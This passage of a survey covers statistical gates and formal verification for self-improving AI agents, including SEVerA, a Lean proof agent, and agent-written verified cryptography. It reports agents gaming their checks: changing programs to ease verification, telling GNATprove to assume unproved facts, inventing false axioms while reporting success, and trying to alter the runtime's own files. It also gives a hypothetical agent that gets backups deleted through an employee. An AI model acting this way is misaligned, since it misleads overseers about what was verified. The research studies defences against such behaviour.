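This kind of certificate applies to one average score on one mix of tasks. If the file agent's score counts only completed filing jobs, a version that deletes backups can still receive a certificate. Including backups in the score might not be enough, since a rare disaster can barely change an average. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses.

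The certificate also does not cover other tasks, such as answering email, or the same filing jobs after the company moves to a different storage system. When the environment changes, someone has to show again that the test tasks represent the real ones, even if each period has its own error budget.

### How many tasks a certificate needs

One way to divide a budget of 5% is to give test k a share of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when the shares are added. The total therefore never exceeds 0.05, however many tests there are.

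Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to stray from its true value, gives a simple test. For n paired tasks with an average difference of x, the gate accepts if

x > √(2 ln(1/αₖ) / n)

For an observed gain of 5 percentage points, x is 0.05, so n must be more than 800 × ln(1/αₖ):

| Test | Permitted error | Paired tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | about 2,950 |
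| 10 | 0.045% | about 6,160 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | about 9,770 |

The number of tasks required grows slowly with the number of tests but quickly as the gain shrinks. An observed gain of 1 point needs 25 times as many tasks as a gain of 5 points, or about 73,800 at the first test. A designer should plan for more tasks than the table lists, because a candidate whose true gain is 5 points will show a smaller gain about half the time and would then fail. By a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 8,140 tasks give such a candidate at least an 80% chance of passing the first test.

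Hoeffding's inequality allows for the greatest possible variation between tasks. Most changes affect the result on only some tasks, and tests that take this into account need far fewer tasks. Suppose tasks are pass or fail, and on 10% of them only the candidate passes, while on 5% only the incumbent passes, so the gain is again 5 points. An exact test that counts only these disagreements would need about 280 tasks at the first test and about 700 at the tenth.

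With small shares of the error budget, the machine still rejects some real improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a candidate with a modest true gain would pass with a limit of 512 observations. It would pass 29% of the time with a permitted error of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time with the tenth share. No test with that share and limit could have passed it more than 14.6% of the time. They also proved that if the strength of the evidence from each test is bounded, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, even over an endless series of tests.

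### Certified and withdrawn results

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues let a program adjust the settings of a numerical method for calculating integrals. They knew the exact value of every setting, so they could count mistakes. A gate that relied on a quick check of eight task pairs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no such mistake and ended with a slightly higher success rate, 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but it used about nine times as many evaluations.

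This is weak evidence for a shared budget, because a gate that allowed each test a 5% error rate also made no mistakes and cost less. In simulations with noisier scores, the shared budget did reduce the proportion of runs with a mistake, from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were accepting changes that had no effect, and the gate with the shared budget ended with a lower score in all four settings because it rejected more real improvements.

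The team also tested the full procedure on an image classifier. In each of two rounds, the system continued the classifier's training at three different learning rates and picked the most promising result. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images, so the gate installed it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but the gate rejected it because it corrected 401 of the incumbent's errors and made 405 new ones. On 12,804 separate images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected candidate would have added only 0.04 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that two tests cannot show whether the error limit holds over a long series.

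Wu and colleagues also withdraw some earlier claims in their revised paper. For two of the original experiments, the plotted statistical bounds do not support the decisions to accept the changes. In a third, the reported gain of 5.5 points was measured against a different baseline, and a matched comparison gives a gain of 1.5 points. They no longer count any of these results as certified improvements.

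### Looking at the results early

An ordinary statistical test keeps to its error rate only if the tester fixes the number of tasks beforehand and checks the result once. Suppose a candidate that is no improvement narrowly fails after 3,000 tasks, and the agent runs 200 more and checks again. If the agent stops at the first pass, each extra check gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck. With unlimited checks, even a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would eventually pass. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, July 2026) points out that self-improving agents check their own statistics every round, so they need tests that allow for repeated checks.

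An anytime-valid test stays within its permitted error rate no matter when the tester looks at the results or stops. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) describes one as a series of bets. The gate starts with one imaginary unit of money. Whenever the candidate and the incumbent disagree on a task, the gate bets half its money on the candidate, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the money does not grow on average, whatever stopping rule the gate uses. The gate accepts the candidate when the money reaches 1/α units, which is 20 for a permitted error rate α of 5%.

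A useless candidate can reach 20 units at most 5% of the time. If it did so more often, a gate that stopped at that point would have more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 unit on average, which is impossible if the bets are not favourable. This is Ville's inequality. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20 units. For the tenth share of the error budget, the threshold is 2,200 units, or 19 straight wins.

A gate that always bets half its money tends to lose money unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements, so it often rejects small improvements. Wu and colleagues spread the money over several bet sizes in their experiment with integrals.

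Shawn tested the method on small language models that revised their own prompts. In one setting, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. A greedy gate, which accepts any change with a higher score, accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were not improvements on a separate set of problems. In all five runs, the betting gate accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. But its 5% limit on false acceptances applies to each decision separately, so 100 useless proposals could still produce up to five false acceptances on average.

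Sengupta combines anytime-valid tests with a shared error budget and notes that a designer can easily exceed it. For example, the shares in one natural-looking schedule add up to 169% of the intended total. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, Sengupta's coding agent solved 34 using GPT-5.5 with all the selected methods switched on, and 29 with them off. Using GLM 5.2, it solved 28 with them on and 24 with them off.

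These results provide little evidence about statistical gates, because Sengupta had switched off the gate for changes to the agent's scaffold to save time. When that gate ran by itself, it accepted no changes, so the agent ran in the same configuration that had solved 29 tasks, but this time it solved 36. If chance can change the score by seven tasks, gains of four and five from single runs are not convincing. Sengupta also leaves open whether the error limit still holds when the agent generates its own proposals and its changes alter the data.

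### The winner's curse

Testing several candidates and picking the one with the highest score creates another problem. Every measured score contains some error, and the highest score is likely to contain a lucky one. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, an October paper, work out its average size. Suppose the candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of s, and their separate measurement errors have a standard deviation of e. If both follow bell curves and the test tasks are fresh, the best-looking candidate's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

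κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here κ depends on the number of candidates and is about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. If four candidates are equally good and the error is 5 points, the apparent winner looks about 5 points better than it is. With sixteen candidates, it looks about 9 points better.

Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current one. Every round used the same test items. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the main study and measured true performance on 600 items that the system never used.

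The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The problem also affected a newer model that started from good instructions. With 16 items, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the unused items fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

A simple correction is to score the original and final instructions on 64 items not used in the selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred unused items.

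Neither correcting the reported gain nor using stricter acceptance rules made the system itself better. One rule, which chose a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the other half, ended 1.6 points below the greedy gate on average, though that difference could be chance. Requiring ordinary significance tests lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on question classification. In early runs, greedy acceptance made the model worse at sorting bank queries, but this failed to replicate in the main study, where the average loss was only 0.6 points and four of the eight runs had no loss.

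### Reusing one benchmark

Hu and Tang's system reused its test items every round, as most self-improving systems do. This breaks the condition that each test must stay valid whatever happened before. An agent that sees its scores can gradually adapt to the particular items, and dividing an error budget among the tests does not account for this. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a solution called REUSE. Under REUSE, the agent learns only whether the gate accepted a candidate and, if there were several, which one.

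Suppose an agent has proposed one candidate in each of nine rounds, and the gate has accepted two. There are 36 possible histories, one for each pair of rounds that could have succeeded. The test items affect the agent's next candidate only through the history, so for any fixed history, an ordinary test of that candidate is valid. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the error budget among all possible histories and apply the union bound.

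Under their formula, a total budget of 5% leaves the tenth test in this example with a permitted error of

0.05 / (10 × 11 × 3 × 4 × 36) ≈ 0.0001%

Accepting an observed gain of 5 points under the Hoeffding test would then take about 11,000 tasks if the whole share went to that decision. That is more than the 6,160 needed with fresh tasks, but every round can reuse the same 11,000. Ten tests with fresh tasks would use about 50,000 in total.

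Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of forest from features of the land. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the team repeated the experiment 30 times. With 2,000 reused test items, a simple gate that accepted the best-scoring candidate made 75 false acceptances, about 19% of its acceptances, while REUSE made none. The final programs improved by almost the same amount, 7.04 points with the simple gate and 7.02 with REUSE, so the benefit of REUSE was a trustworthy record of which changes had helped.

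Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use a looser standard. They limit the expected share of bad changes among those accepted, rather than the chance of any bad change, and they count a change as bad only if it lowers the score by at least a chosen tolerance. In their tests on question answering and programming, an average of 2.8% of accepted changes were no better than the version they replaced, compared with 45.6% for a greedy gate. The looser standard lets more changes through, but small losses can add up. With a tolerance of 1 point, ten accepted changes could together lower the score by almost 10 points without any counting as bad. The guarantee also depends on an assumed limit to the bias from reusing test items, whereas REUSE avoids that assumption by restricting what the agent learns.

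### When the scorer is wrong

All these methods accept the score on each task without checking it. Many agents are scored by another language model, and a biased scorer can lead to a valid certificate for the wrong quantity. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) measured how well language-model judges agree with a trusted check, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.

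On 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks, a language-model judge scored 0.70 when compared with a program that checked the resulting database. It accepted 10% of the failed attempts and rejected 21% of the successful ones. Its mistakes came from only three tasks, so the score is uncertain (95% range 0.36 to 1.00). Another judge, on the researchers' own platform, was supposed to penalise unbalanced training data. In 9 of 37 configurations, it gave the same score however unbalanced the data were, without showing an error message. Removing the relevant information from the judge's input and checking whether the score changes can expose this fault.

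Wang and Qi also tested whether weaker judges choose worse changes by randomly reversing some of the trusted check's verdicts. As agreement with the original verdicts fell from 1 to 0, the average loss from choosing the wrong change rose to 6.7 points. This could be chance, since there were only 20 test tasks, and they estimate that a clear answer would need about 220. Retail tasks showed no such trend, but the candidate changes there were so similar that Wang and Qi consider replication untested rather than failed. Even with a perfect judge, the airline agent overstated its own gain by 20 points, but this result was also not statistically significant and did not recur in retail.

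Since any of these gates can accept a bad change, Wang and Qi also tested ways to undo such a change. Restoring a saved copy of the old prompt brought back the agent's original behaviour, but asking a model to write a reversal did not. While in use, the accepted changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and restoring the old prompt could not undo those outcomes.

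## SEVerA: agents that change themselves within proved constraints

A statistical certificate limits how often an agent adopts a useless change, but it cannot guarantee that the agent never takes a forbidden action. In *SEVerA* (Self-Evolving Verified Agents), Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) use proof to rule out such actions. They write down a condition that the agent must always meet, and a verifier proves that the agent meets it on every permitted input. They then measure improvement by testing how well the agent does its job on examples. They describe SEVerA as the first method for building self-evolving agents with verifiable guarantees.

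### A hard constraint and a soft goal

In SEVerA, one language model, the planner, writes a program that calls other models and tools. That program is the agent, f. The task is to

maximise the average of R(x, f(x)) over the training examples,
provided that Φ(x) → Ψ(x, f(x)) for every input x

R is a reward that measures performance, Φ is the precondition and Ψ is the postcondition. Developers build both conditions from checking programs that they supply and trust. The work has four stages:

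1. The planner defines guarded model calls, which are the only way the agent may use a model.
2. It writes an agent program that uses these calls, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
3. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the constraint. If it fails, the planner receives the error and tries again.
4. If the models' weights are accessible, the system tunes them to raise the reward.

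Each guarded call has its own contract. The guard runs the model and checks the output against the contract. If the output fails, the guard adds the failed conditions to the prompt and runs the model again, up to five times in the experiments. If every attempt fails, the guard uses a fallback, a simple program that doesn't use a model. The verifier has already proved that the fallback meets the contract, so the guard returns an acceptable output whatever the model produces, and nobody has to prove anything about the model.

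### One constraint from specification to runtime

Dafny's verifier often needs hints, called annotations, such as loop invariants, before it can prove a program correct. In one of SEVerA's tests, the agent has to add a program's missing annotations. Earlier agents sometimes cheated at this task by changing the program, for instance by altering a variable's starting value, so that the verifier checked a different program that was easier to prove correct.

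Banerjee and colleagues rule this out with a checker called noDiff, which compares two programs, ignoring their annotations. The specification requires that if the input is a valid Dafny program, the output is also valid and noDiff finds no difference between the two.

The planner turned this into a contract for each model call, with a fallback that returns the original program unchanged. To prove that the fallback meets the contract, the verifier needs an axiom stating that a program does not differ from itself. The agent program keeps the best version found so far, starting with the original, and replaces it only with the output of a guarded call. Its main loop therefore maintains the invariant that the best version does not differ from the original, and this still holds when the agent returns its answer.

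Suppose the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, changes a starting value from 0 to 1 while the agent is running. NoDiff detects the change, and the guard rejects the output and calls the model again. After five such failures, the guard returns the original program without annotations, and the agent runs the verifier on it. If the program does not pass, the agent makes another guarded call with the verifier's error in the prompt, up to five guarded calls in all. If no version passes, the user gets an unproved version with the same code as the original. This answer is usually useless, but it does not disguise the failure. In one of the two Dafny benchmarks, the fallback supplied the final output in 5.1% of cases.

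The example agent in the paper proves slightly less than the specification requires. Its contracts include only noDiff and omit the condition that the output must be a valid program. Perhaps noDiff rejects invalid programs anyway, but its stated contract doesn't guarantee that.

### Tuning after the proof

The guarantee does not depend on the model's weights, so the system can tune them afterwards without a new proof. In a test that illustrates this with a simpler kind of model, the agent had to recover an unknown formula from noisy data, given that the formula's value is at least x^0.8 when x is between 0 and 1, and at least √x when x is above 1.

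The verifier rejected the straight line ax + b, with a and b each between 0 and 1, because some values in that range would break the constraint. It accepted a × x^d, with guards that keep a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Every formula within those limits meets the constraint, so tuning could use any of them. Tuning produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

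The proof still depends on trusting the axioms, the checkers, Dafny's verifier and the tool that translates the finished agent into Python. One axiom states that a customer-service agent may always transfer a customer to a human, which is the fallback in that test. If noDiff wrongly treated some change as an annotation, the theorem would still hold, but the agent could cheat.

### What was proved and what was only measured

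Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on two sets of Dafny programs, school mathematics problems whose answers must be valid formulas, and simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In the customer service tests, a checker called Agent-C compares every tool call with the company's policy. The table gives the success rate, with the share of cases that broke the constraint in brackets. A Dafny program counts as a success if it passes the verifier and is unchanged apart from its annotations.

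| Test | Model alone | Best earlier method | SEVerA's search without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% (8.1%) | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% (0%) |
| DafnyBench | 68.7% (10.3%) | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Shop | 11.3% (76.3%) | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% (0%) |
| Airline | 13.2% (68.4%) | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% (0%) |
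| Mathematics | 38.3% (10.6%) | 44.7% (2.1%) | – | 66.0% (0%) |

The proof predicts the zeros in the last column, and they would hold for any number of further inputs if the trusted base is correct. The success rates are ordinary test results. The airline test had 38 conversations after training tasks and examples were set aside. SEVerA succeeded in 20 of them and the unconstrained search in 17, a difference that could easily be chance. SEVerA's lead over Agent-C, which ran on the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scored 47.3% according to an earlier paper, could also easily be chance. The mathematics result is stronger, with 31 correct answers out of 47 compared with 21 for the best earlier method.

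Banerjee and colleagues argue that constraints also make agents better at their tasks, because they rule out shortcuts during the search. The gains remain between 5.9 and 21.3 points after excluding every case that used the fallback, so the fallback does not explain them. But in the customer-service comparison, the planner for the unconstrained search did not have the policy specification, so some of SEVerA's advantage there may come from the extra information.

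The SEVerA paper proves one theorem about performance. If the reward always ranks outputs that meet the constraint above those that break it, and a suitable fallback exists, then some verified program scores at least as well as the unguarded model. The proof constructs this program by putting one guard around the whole model. The theorem does not show that a better program exists or that the planner will find one.

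SEVerA is a sound acceptance gate for the constraint but not for improvement, since it keeps the verified agent with the highest training reward. It is also incomplete, because the verifier rejects any program it cannot prove correct within a time limit. In the formula-finding test, SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of 35 problems.

SEVerA avoids the Löbian obstacle because the agents it produces never replace the verifier. The planner can rewrite the agent repeatedly, but Dafny checks each version against the same constraint. SEVerA tuned the weights of only the mathematics and formula-finding agents. For mathematics, tuning raised the score from 25 correct answers to 31. The gains on the Dafny and customer-service tests came entirely from new programs and prompts.

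### Checking the output of an agent that rewrites itself

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes proofs in Lean and can rewrite its own prompts, tools and working method. A fixed program that the agent cannot change, called the trusted runtime, determines whether each proof counts, but the paper proves nothing about the agent's code.

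The runtime ignores the agent's own report of success, because an agent that can edit code next to the scoring system could simply report that it had solved everything. It takes the original theorem, attaches the agent's proof and runs Lean again. Several other rules close off ways of cheating:

- The proof may not contain commands that would let the agent substitute a different theorem.
- It may not contain *sorry* or *admit*, placeholders for missing parts of a proof.
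- The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of its files.
- The runtime reverts or rejects any change to its own files and records the attempt.

One version of the agent built search tools that started other programs, which the runtime forbids. A descendant of that version dropped the tools, but its score fell sharply.

The starting agent solved 12.7% of 244 problems that were not used in its development. After 15 generations, the best version solved 45.1%. Most of the improvement came from checking theorem names before using them and from correcting proofs after reading Lean's error messages. During development, the system gradually replaced problems that every agent could solve with harder ones. A second run, which kept the same problems throughout, produced an agent that solved 32.0%.

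Lean checked every solution, so the agent's reports could not inflate these scores. The comparison between the two runs is less certain. Li and colleagues tested nine agents from the first run on the 244 problems but only two from the second, which gave the first run more chances at a lucky score. Sampling error is too small to explain the 13-point gap, but there was only one run of each kind, and another could have gone differently.

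SEVerA's guarantee applies while its agent is working, whereas the runtime from Li and colleagues only ensures that a false proof earns no credit. That is usually enough for a mathematical proof, because a wrong attempt does no harm. A customer-service agent needs a check before each action, because rejecting its report afterwards would not undo a wrongful refund.

### The same invariants at every release

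A system also changes when its developers add features, and a new feature can bypass an old safeguard. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* describes a system whose developer, Deepak Soni, rechecks a set of standing invariants at every release. The main one is that no action takes effect without a single-use token, which a control program issues only after approving that action. Soni also writes each feature's acceptance tests before writing the feature.

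The system can tighten its own safety policy without a person's approval. In a demonstration, it lowered its threshold for alerting someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. Loosening the policy always requires a person's approval, and a fixed part of the system decides whether a proposed change tightens or loosens it.

Soni's program checked all 291 possible states of the core's model and confirmed three invariants: actions need a token, tokens work only once, and an agent takes no further action after a supervisor stops it. To show that the check can fail, Soni built three deliberately broken models. The program found a violation in each, including a four-step way around the token rule.

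Over six further releases, the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and the original action-safety invariants passed unmodified every time. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because if nobody has changed the model since the last release, checking it again must give the same result even if the new code behaves differently. The link between model and code depends on replaying records of the system's actions through the model, and the million records in the main test were synthetic.

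In a separate hardware test, the gate let a small model's accuracy rise from 20% to 70% and rejected a change that raised only the model's confidence. Soni describes all these results as self-graded. He planned to let outsiders attack the system and to publish its performance against thresholds fixed in advance, but had finished neither when he wrote the paper. The other two teams also ran their own experiments, though they mostly used public benchmarks, and anyone with Lean could check Li and colleagues' solutions.

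### Proofs about the world outside the computer

All three designs prove or check properties of things inside a computer, such as program text, tool calls and tokens. Suppose a guard checks every command from the file agent and blocks any that would delete a backup. The agent could still get the backups deleted by emailing an employee and asking them to empty the backup folder, because every command it issued would pass the check. A proof that ruled this out would need assumptions about how people respond to emails.

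*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes making such assumptions explicit. A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

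The world model does not have to be complete, but where possible it should be a conservative over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that could not. A model of the file agent's surroundings might allow any employee who receives an email to delete any file. If the backups are safe even then, they are safe from real employees, who are more careful. But a more permissive model supports fewer proofs. With this one, the proof would probably succeed only if the agent could not send emails or no recipient had access to the backups.

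In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that adequate world models are possible. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that one kind of proposal would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

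Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. A specification can include probabilities, so the guarantee might be that harm is very unlikely. This corrects Dickson's description of the proposal but does not answer his objection to world models. If the model leaves out how harm occurs, a calculated risk of one in a million is little evidence of the real risk.

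Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that follow from the axioms. It therefore doesn't support the stronger claim, which some supporters base on it, that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. A system may be safe because of a fact about its surroundings that the axioms leave out, and then there may be no proof.

Nora Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, names Dickson's essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the most substantive criticisms. It suggests using the approach for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asks how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. The commenter expects the approach to fail here unless it means not building such systems or limiting them to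 tasks people can formally verify.

Another comment calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and adds that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its guarantee were real. The second point is unconvincing because a guarantee of this kind holds only while the world model is accurate, and monitoring can reveal when it no longer is.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on software. According to another response in the same discussion, much of the programme is undeveloped, but AI has a real use in making software more secure. Most progress since 2025 has been of this kind. SEVerA proves constraints on an agent's program and tool calls, and AI agents wrote most of the proofs for SymCrypt. Neither project needed a model of chemistry or human behaviour.

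Even for software, writing the specification can be difficult. Verina is a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks in a single attempt, but a sound and complete specification for only 51.0%. Newer models are much stronger.

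## Defects in software that had been proved correct

A program can fail even when its specification is good and its proof is valid, because the proof rarely covers everything that runs. The seL4 microkernel's developers, for example, publish a list of what their proof assumes.

### The seL4 kernel and its assumptions

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the computer. A microkernel keeps this critical part small. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code at the time.

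They proved that the C code refines an abstract specification, which means that the specification allows everything the code can do. They defined when a state of the C program corresponds to a state of the specification, then showed that whenever the code takes a step from a corresponding state, the specification permits a matching step after which the states still correspond. They did this in two stages, using a more detailed specification between the abstract one and the code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and required more than 150 invariants.

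If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never enters an endless loop, and resists every attack that relies on malformed requests. The main assumptions in 2009 were that:

- the GCC compiler translated the C code correctly;
- the assembly code was correct;
- about 1,200 lines of boot code started the kernel in the right state;
- the hardware worked, and the kernel managed the processor's caches and address-translation hardware correctly.

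Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. But the abstract specification is about a third the size of the C code when both use the same notation, so people have less to review.

In 2013 the team removed the compiler from the list. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein proved that the 11,736 machine instructions GCC had produced behaved as the verified C code required. GCC may still contain bugs, but a bug that changed the kernel's behaviour would make this proof fail. To make the proof manageable, they used a lower optimisation level, which slowed system calls by 15–20%. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* describes a later version for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

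Sewell and colleagues first tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, a C compiler that has its own correctness proof. They found the result unsatisfactory because the two proofs might rely on different interpretations of the C standard, especially where the kernel's programmers deliberately broke it. Even if both proofs were valid, they might not together guarantee that the compiled kernel was correct.

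seL4's current list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, still includes the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware. It also warns that devices with direct access to memory could overwrite the kernel. A separate proof of confidentiality assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers say that this assumption is false and that the proof does not cover timing leaks.

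The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, despite continual testing and use. It also reports small defects over the same period in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the parts that depend on assumptions about the compiler and hardware. A functional defect here means a departure from the specification, so this record does not show whether the specification itself meets users' needs.

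### Outsiders who looked for bugs

Yang and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. If two compilers turn the same valid source code into programs that behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. Sewell and colleagues report that the tests exposed 325 previously unknown defects in 11 compilers. Five were in CompCert, all in its front end, which reads the source code and had not been proved correct. In a passage quoted in seL4, Yang and colleagues say they spent about six years of processor time on CompCert without making its latest version generate wrong code.

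Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data consistently. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers, returned wrong results or invalidated the proofs' guarantees. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, posted part of the paper's abstract to a mailing list for safety engineers. Faria (2017) replied that the extract might mislead people, and added a passage saying where the bugs were:

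- in the specifications;
- in the shim layer, the interface code that connects a verified protocol to the operating system;
- in auxiliary tools, such as scripts that run the verifier and print its results.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months but found none in the verified protocols. Lecture notes from MIT, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, explain that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. IronFleet's specification, for example, did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once.

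Neither search could prove that the verified parts were free of bugs. But both found bugs in the surrounding code, so weak testing alone does not explain why they found none in the verified parts.

### Security software written by agents

AI agents now write verified software as well. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote encryption routines, network protocols and a messaging client in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. The agents ran first on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A supervisor gave them directions and reviewed their work but wrote no code or proofs for them. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 proof obligations for about 77,700 lines of code, including one component written by a person.

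The number of obligations is a poor measure of proof coverage, meaning which properties, code and inputs the proofs address. For the network protocols and the quantum-resistant schemes, the proofs mainly rule out run-time errors such as overflow or reading outside an array. They do not show that the code computes the right answer, so a verdict has to include the proved property as well as the number of obligations.

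One such defect was in FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a secret key. The encoding routine always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. The code passed every proof obligation and the standard test cases for that set, but it failed the test cases for the larger sets. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The FrodoKEM proofs covered only run-time errors, so it would be more exact to say that no proved specification defined what the encoder should output.

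Another defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The standard and the agent's code derived each encryption key as follows:

- standard: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
- agent: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, X is a letter that identifies the key, and ‖ joins the parts. The agent had swapped H and X, and no proof obligation required the correct order. The opening handshake still worked because it does not use these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Testing the program against itself would not have exposed the mistake, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and could have decrypted each other's packets.

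Timing was another gap, as it was for SymCrypt, although Philipp does not describe a specific leak. If a routine takes longer for some secret keys than for others, an attacker who times it may learn something about the key. Philipp added automatic timing tests for several routines, but they check only the cases they run.

The agents also evaded the verifier. When one agent could not prove some obligations for another quantum-resistant scheme, it told GNATprove to assume the missing facts and reported success. A reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the practice. Agents then excluded code from verification in many places. Philipp could not ban exclusions outright because some code, such as code that handles network connections, has to stay outside SPARK. The new rules therefore still depend on written instructions and human review.

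Finally, the proofs apply to the source code, and Philipp used a compiler that had not been proved correct. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that if a compiler silently generates wrong code, both code review and source-level verification will miss the error.

### What CryptoProver proved and what it invented

In August 2026, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, reported on CryptoProver, a system in which an agent writes proofs about existing code. Their main test was curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. People supplied:

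- the code, which the agent could not change;
- a contract for each public function, stating what callers may rely on;
- a trusted library of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms;
- the order in which to prove the parts.

The agent wrote the intermediate specifications and all the proofs that connected the contracts to the trusted library. This took 11.4 hours and cost about $467. The result then passed all 2,031 checks in the Verus verifier. The proof uses 48 axioms, all from the trusted library.

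In an earlier version, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the checks after 451 rounds of work, but a manual audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had invented. Ten of those axioms were false. One let it conclude that any sequence of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve, which made it trivial to "prove" the compression routine correct. Five other proofs passed on their own but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

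The same model later proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45 when it started from a fresh session, so it was capable of the task. Sun, Fong and colleagues blame long sessions and unenforced rules. Their software had automatically enforced the rule against changing the specification, and that rule held in every round. The rules against inventing axioms and breaking other proofs were only written in the agent's instructions. The final system runs eight automatic checks, which enforce these rules too.

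Sun, Fong and colleagues say that the result still depends on the contracts, the trusted library, Verus and its solver. Their automatic checks block only the forms of cheating that the researchers anticipated. The proof also does not show that the cryptography is secure, that the contracts are adequate or that the running time leaks no information. CryptoProver later verified the portable version of a ChaCha20 cipher implementation in 15 minutes, but not the versions written for special processor instructions.

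### A bug underneath a Lean program

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) sets out the goal that users of AI-written software should need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. An AI system would write the program and its proof, and a verified compiler would produce the final code.

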